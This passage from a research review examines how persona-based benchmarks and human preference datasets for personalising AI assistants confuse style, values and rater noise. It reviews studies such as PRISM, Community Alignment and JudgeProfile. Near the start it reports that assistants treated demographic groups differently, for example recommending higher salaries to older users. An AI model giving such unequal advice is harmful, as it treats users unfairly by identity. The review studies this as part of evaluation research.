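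How a profile is presented also affects the results. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven assistants about a user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four gave either the user's name or an explicit statement of the trait, in either the system's instructions or the user's message. The other two used real earlier conversations from PRISM or synthetic ones from PersonaMem-v2. The assistants then gave advice, judged claims and helped with political writing.

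Answers correlated strongly across the different ways of indicating a user's identity, at 0.91 to 0.96, but the conclusions about bias differed. Of 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race, assistants treated groups significantly differently in one when a name appeared in the system's instructions, nine with real conversation histories, and 20 when users stated their identity in the message. For example, assistants recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the age was explicit. The high correlations probably reflect differences between the questions, which affect an answer far more than the user's identity does.

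Many benchmarks state the persona's attributes outright. Weeber and colleagues found that this method produced the most differences between groups, though they studied how assistants respond to users, not how simulated users judge responses. A benchmark may therefore overstate how much identity matters in ordinary conversations, where users seldom mention their age or race.

### When unrealistic personas are good enough

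Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users behave like people. They compare PersonalLLM with ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures used to test image recognition. Telling 120 dog breeds apart isn't a realistic task, but methods that did better on ImageNet also helped with practical tasks. Similarly, a system that can't learn that a simulated user wants short, formal answers is unlikely to learn what a real user wants.

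On this view, realistic proportions can even be a drawback. *Persona Generators* (2026) recommends covering the whole range of possible opinions, including rare and hostile ones, to find where a system fails. A sample that matched the population might contain too few unusual users to reveal that models do badly on preferences that go against a stereotype. In a related argument, Ghate and colleagues treat their controlled tests as an upper limit on performance, since a reward model that fails on clear, artificial examples will probably do worse on messy real ones.

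Some evidence suggests that learning from invented users can help real people. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the features learned from their 84 style-based users on 28 volunteers. After each volunteer made 15 choices, a system rewrote GPT-4o's answers to suit that person. The volunteers preferred the rewritten answers 67% of the time. However, no volunteer compared an answer rewritten for them with one rewritten for somebody else, so some of the changes may have appealed to everyone. All the volunteers were graduate students or researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering.

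Other results are less encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal AI, and simulated participants preferred its responses to generic ones 62% of the time. But in PRISM-X, real participants were less likely to choose a model with a written profile than the same kind of model without one. The two studies used different models and profiles, but the simulation also favored personalized responses, because the judge's description of each user contained the same instructions as the assistant's prompt. The judge could therefore reward a response simply for following them.

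The defence is strongest when the claim is only that a system can adapt to a known preference. It is weaker when developers use a benchmark to choose between systems, because the mixture of tests can decide the winner. Suppose that system A is better at serving tastes in style and system B is better at serving values:

| System | Correct on style | Correct on values | Overall, if two-thirds of pairs test values | Overall, if a tenth of pairs test values |
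|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 70% | 87% |
| B | 65% | 85% | 78% | 67% |

System B wins with the mixture used in EVALUESTEER, but A wins by a wide margin if values matter in only a tenth of cases. Reporting the two scores separately makes this visible, but to choose between the systems, developers still need to know what their own users disagree about. Few studies address this question. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that used personas, found that 43% targeted a general population without defining it further, and only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

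## How style, values and noise are mistaken for one another

Developers usually look at their users' choices to learn what those users disagree about. But two people can make the same choice for different reasons, and whether their choices reveal this difference depends on which responses they compare.

Suppose that Mia and Omar both ask whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Mia cares only about length. Omar cares only about balance, because he thinks an assistant has no business taking sides in politics. Response A is long and covers both sides, while response B is short and argues for the ban. If we score a long response 1 for length and a short one 0, and a balanced response 1 for balance and a one-sided one 0, then:

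reward = (length weight × length) + (balance weight × balance)

Mia's weights are 1 and 0, and Omar's are 0 and 1. For both of them, A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that each will pick A 73% of the time. If every pair in a dataset were like this one, nobody could tell Mia's taste from Omar's conviction, however many votes were collected.

Now suppose the long response argues for the ban and the short one is balanced. Mia picks the long one 73% of the time and Omar picks it 27%, although their weights have not changed. Choices on the first pair depend only on the sum of a person's two weights, which is 1 for both Mia and Omar. Choices on the second pair depend on the length weight minus the balance weight, which is 1 for Mia and −1 for Omar. We can work out each weight from the sum and the difference.

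| Responses compared | Mia picks the first | Omar picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Long and balanced, short and one-sided | 73% | 73% |
| Long and one-sided, short and balanced | 73% | 27% |
| Long and balanced, long and one-sided | 50% | 73% |
| Long and balanced, short and balanced | 73% | 50% |

In a crossed design, researchers write responses in every combination of the features they want to separate. Here, the responses would be long or short and balanced or one-sided, so style and value content would vary independently. EVALUESTEER has pairs of this kind but uses them to test reward models rather than to find out what people prefer.

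Researchers can also use the same four responses to detect preferences that depend on the combination of length and balance. Omar might enjoy a long response when it is balanced but find it a tiresome lecture when it is one-sided. Researchers could check this by comparing long and short responses separately for balanced and one-sided content.

In real datasets, length and balance are rarely perfectly correlated, but even a partial correlation makes their weights harder to estimate. If the differences in length and balance have a correlation of r across pairs, researchers need roughly 1 / (1 − r²) times as many comparisons to estimate either weight as precisely as they would if the differences were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 raises the number by a third, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it about five times as large.

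Failing to measure one of the features is worse, because more data won't correct the error. If a study records length but not balance, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, Omar will appear to give length a weight of roughly half a unit, even though he doesn't care about length.

### Why length and values go together

Explaining two positions takes more words than explaining one, so balanced responses will often be longer. There is also evidence that the values a language model expresses change with the length of its answer.

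*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five small models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It used 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether a woman should make her health condition public. Each choice is linked to a set of values. In this example, speaking out is linked to honesty and courage, and staying silent is linked to privacy and independence.

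In the short version of the test, the models chose what to do. The researchers inferred the strength of each of 301 values from these choices using a method that video games use to rate individual players from the results of team matches. In the long version, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the ones they favoured most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value counted as stronger the earlier it appeared.

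The values from the short answers correlated only weakly with those from the long ones, and assistant training improved the match modestly. Differences in how the two versions measure values could explain part of the mismatch. But the long answers also differed among themselves, even though the researchers scored them all by the same method. Lists of 5 arguments matched lists of 10 or 20 less closely than lists of 10 matched lists of 20.

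If current assistants behave the same way, someone who asks for a shorter answer may get one that also expresses different values. A rater comparing the two versions would then be choosing between values too, but a dataset would record a choice of the shorter one as a preference for brevity. The models in the study had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the assistants people use now.

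Nair and Wang found that the more strongly a model favoured a value, the less specific its arguments for that value tended to be. A rater who likes concrete detail might therefore keep rejecting arguments for a value such as honesty because they are vague, and seem to care little about honesty itself.

Raters can also mistake style for substance. In PRISM, people tended to see longer responses as more factual, so a rater who sincerely says "I chose the more factual one" may have been reacting to length.

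### Whether people see the same differences

The example of Mia and Omar assumed that they agree on which response is balanced. Anyone can tell which response is longer by counting words, but a supporter of the car ban might consider a response fair that an opponent considers slanted. The two could value balance equally and still choose different responses.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of disagreement. Perception is how a judge compares two responses on particular attributes, such as clarity, correctness or detail. Prioritisation is how much each attribute counts towards the judge's overall choice. In the formula above, perception determines the scores for length and balance, and prioritisation determines the weights.

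The judges were mostly language models. Twenty-one models compared 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes. The models saw each pair in both orders.

Two models agreed on which response had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time even when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two plans for a home workout. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight all rated the first more insightful. The models apparently differed in whether they gave more weight to insight or specificity.

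These averages exclude two models with a strong bias towards one position, and they count an attribute only when each model gave the same verdict in both orders. That rule removes many close calls, so it probably raises agreement. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that influenced choices most. Models that chose different winners agreed 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. By chance, they would agree about half the time. Some apparent differences in priorities may therefore be disagreements about the facts.

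Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and found that each model had stable priorities of its own. Each model's weights were highly consistent across two halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 or more, while the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.61.

The study has much less evidence about people. Seven raters judged 23 hand-picked cases. On the 21 that had divided the models, pairs of raters agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on its attributes 92.8% of the time. The models showed the same pattern, but the sample of people is far too small to estimate how much weight anyone gives each attribute. People might also agree less about whether a response on abortion is balanced than about whether one workout plan is more specific than another.

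The distinction between perception and priorities is separate from the one between style and values. People who give extra weight to detail do so out of taste or practical need, but those who give extra weight to harmlessness may have a moral reason. Values can also affect perception, as when two people disagree about which positions on abortion a fair answer has to include. Separating perception from priorities matters for personalisation. If two users both want balance but disagree about what counts as balanced, an assistant can't satisfy them by adjusting how much balance each gets.

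### Finding and naming what divides raters

Cao and colleagues chose their 87 attributes in advance, so they could have missed something that matters to raters. Two other methods instead use the data to look for the dimensions on which preferences differ.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) convert each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of responses, they subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features in a fixed set. They use 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair.

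The features have no names at first, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's own. They then estimate how much each feature affects raters' choices, holding length constant.

This procedure separates a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict raters' choices.

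Raters for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's are fairly uniform in style and differ more in topic and values. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the candidate responses were generated, since only Community Alignment's came from a model prompted to make them diverse.

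The PRISM results also show that "balance" needs a careful definition. Raters favoured a neutral tone that avoided partisan language, which raised a response's chance of winning by 9 percentage points. Firm opinions lowered that chance by 8 points, and refusals to give any opinion on controversial topics lowered it by 14. A researcher who counted such refusals as balanced would underestimate how much people care about balance.

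In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varied between raters. These are the five features that divided raters most:

| The response… | Average weight | Standard deviation between raters | Raters with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses prose, not a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| drafts text as plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | about 13% |
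| gives practical suggestions, without turning to ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |
| emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | about 11% |

The 18% is the researchers' own estimate, and the other percentages follow from the first two columns if the weights follow a bell curve.

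The two most divisive features are matters of style, even though the dataset was designed to bring out differences in values. The features all have the same overall spread, so we can compare their contributions to disagreement by squaring their standard deviations. The choice between prose and lists, the most divisive feature, contributes 0.18, while sustainability contributes 0.05.

The other three features look more like values, but their names can mislead. Mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though about 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had usually been irrelevant to the request. For instance, one response told someone who wanted stylish outfits for a formal event to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake.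 An environmentalist could reject that response because it didn't answer the question.

Raters may dislike mentions of sustainability and spiritual reflections on average because they are irrelevant to the request, but irrelevance doesn't explain as well why raters disagree about them. The effect of sustainability on raters' choices varied significantly with their politics and country, and the effect of spiritual reflections varied with their politics and education. By contrast, the effect of using prose rather than lists varied with age, education and gender. These patterns fit the idea that values influence reactions to sustainability and spirituality even when most people want a practical answer. However, the published significance tests don't show how large the differences between groups are.

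The researchers also tested whether knowing one of a rater's tastes improves predictions. They fitted a general model to raters with few judgements, then used up to 16 conversations from each remaining rater to estimate how that person felt about prose and lists. This raised predictive accuracy by up to 1.1%, measured by AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. They chose this feature partly because personalising layout is less risky than personalising politics.

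Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, take a different approach. Each person's reward is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of their own:

weights of one person = shared weights + personal deviation

The method learns both parts together, along with the features the weights apply to. The researchers can then set all the personal deviations to zero and measure how much worse the predictions become. In Community Alignment, doing this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In PRISM, the deviations gave no reliable benefit either. The results were similar for the raters with the most data and for newcomers whose deviations were learned from up to 50 of their choices.

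To check that the method can find personal preferences when they exist, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known and often opposite tastes. Predictions based on a user's own preferences were 40 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on another user's. They also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But the planted preferences were strong, and the researchers acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker ones or ones that their features don't represent.

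The researchers described only the shared preference, because the personal deviations had no predictive value. They compared it with eleven concepts, each defined by pairs of responses that a language model had written to differ on that concept. It matched five of them beyond what an existing reward model already captured: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Fluency, formatting and a confident tone are matters of style, while helpfulness is closer to general quality. None of the five is a contested value, and all of them describe the preference that raters share rather than their differences.

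Even these names are unreliable. When a second language model wrote the contrasting responses, diversity no longer matched, and the two models' versions of repetition had little in common, with a similarity of −0.25 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The concepts labelled "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98. A reward model that seemed to encode values on this measure might only be encoding caution.

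The two studies reach different conclusions about personal preferences in Community Alignment but don't contradict each other. Movva and colleagues estimated a single number per person, for a feature they had already identified as the most divisive, and gained very little. Eldagla and colleagues tried to learn each person's preferences more broadly, typically from 225 comparisons per person. A gain as small as the one Movva and colleagues found could easily disappear when there is so much more to estimate.

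### How often people contradict themselves

So far, Mia and Omar have had fixed weights, and the 73% has been the only element of chance. Researchers have to ask the same people again to distinguish a lasting difference from a choice that either person might reverse tomorrow.

In the headphones example, 60% of people chose the simple explanation 90% of the time and the rest chose it 10% of the time. A population in which everybody chose it 58% of the time would produce the same share of votes, and two strangers would agree 51% of the time in either population. But one person who answers twice agrees with themselves 82% of the time in the first and 51% in the second. In general:

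agreement with oneself − agreement between people = 2 × variance of people's probabilities

The left side is zero when everyone has the same probability of choosing a response, and grows as people's lasting preferences differ more. The formula assumes people make a fresh choice each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, researchers will underestimate noise.

Few studies measure how often people repeat their own choices between AI responses. The best measurement is still from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated comparisons after three days and did not choose the same response in 32% of them. Because the "slightly better" choices were so unstable, the researchers tested their models only on choices that people had first marked as "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but it would also discard genuine but mild preferences about style.

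In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a much larger study from a different field, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them.

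The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. A person who departs 6% of the time will answer a repeated question differently about 11% of the time (2 × 0.06 × 0.94). At 20%, this rises to 32%, the same as for the AI responses. These participants were probably more careful than most, since the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or dropped out early.

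All the patient descriptions used the same plain format, so tone and layout can't explain the reversals. People contradicted themselves on a purely moral question, most often when there were strong considerations on both sides. We therefore can't assume that disagreements over values are stable and only disagreements over style are noisy. Two people with the same moral outlook may often disagree on a hard case because both are close to undecided.

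Reversals are not always noise. Some participants came to rely more on the factor they considered most important, perhaps because they had worked out what they believed, or because they were tired and wanted to finish. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to different factors. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell a considered change of mind from fatigue by looking at choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons. Unstable choices matter for personalisation because a model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

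### When noise looks like a difference in values

PRISM had no planned repeat judgements, but Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which someone had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Some of these differences may not be noise, because the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases. In the other 71, the rater may have noticed a real difference.

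The researchers examined 44 of the cases in which everything was identical, including the model, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. These 25 included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk, but none of the four about contested values. This difference is weak evidence that people have firmer views on values, because it results to some extent from the method. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content.

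The same researchers also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for much the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

If the person would give the same two ratings again, the wording caused the difference between them, and what looks like a judgement about danger is partly a reaction to style. If not, the difference is noise. We can't tell which, because each person rated each version only once.

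Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also seemed more permissive. Their harm ratings averaged 13 points lower than those of consistent raters, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction rather than averaging out.

Noise can be mistaken for values. Suppose someone believes a set of prompts deserves a harm rating of 80, but answers at random half the time, and those random answers average 50. Their overall average will be 65, which makes them look 15 points more permissive than they are.

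Values can also be mistaken for noise. A person who rates every dangerous prompt between 95 and 100 can't show much inconsistency, because the top of the scale leaves little room for it. Someone with a more permissive outlook uses the middle of the scale, where ratings can vary more. A researcher who removed "unreliable" raters would then be removing people for their values. Telling values from noise would take repeated ratings of the same prompts and some allowance for where on the scale each person's ratings fall.

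Researchers can sometimes detect inconsistency without repeating a question. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single ranking fits all three choices. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students who compared good responses to complex questions often contradicted themselves, sometimes in cycles like this. But a cycle isn't necessarily random, because the rater may have chosen A for its brevity, B for its balance and C for its accuracy, and would then make the same choices again.

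### Items, raters or the task

Raters may apply different criteria depending on how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 pairs of responses in two ways. In one task, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which was better, if either, and by how much. The same two students judged each pair in both tasks, at different times.

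Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for the direct comparisons. But the students disagreed over different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, which happened with about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets.

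The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on the task. The low overlap counts against the idea that certain prompts reliably divide people, but it could also result from noise. Two tired students who happen to disagree sharply about a pair on Monday may well agree on Thursday, whatever the format. To separate the two explanations, some students would have had to do the same task twice.

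The students' agreement with themselves is ambiguous in the same way. Their scores and their direct comparisons implied the same preference 60% of the time. In most of the mismatches, they expressed no preference in one of the two tasks, and they favoured opposite responses in only 12% of cases. Some of these reversals may be chance, but others may be systematic, since psychologists have long known that people can choose one option in a direct comparison but score the other higher.

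Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined. Half of the response pairs came from a dataset about helpfulness and half from one about avoiding harm. In one example, a user insists on learning how to steal a car. One response suggests using a ride-hailing app, and the other says that the law exists for a reason. A student who sees the first response alone might score it for usefulness, then notice the moral difference when comparing the two. If so, the format would determine whether the student's answer reflected a practical judgement or a moral one.

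Replacing the students with language models didn't help to identify the divisive pairs. The models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, mostly agreed with one another more than the students did, and the pairs they disagreed on barely overlapped with the pairs that divided the students (less than 0.07). Some of the models in JudgeProfile are much larger, but Cao and colleagues also selected their difficult cases by disagreement among models, so those cases may not be the ones that divide people.
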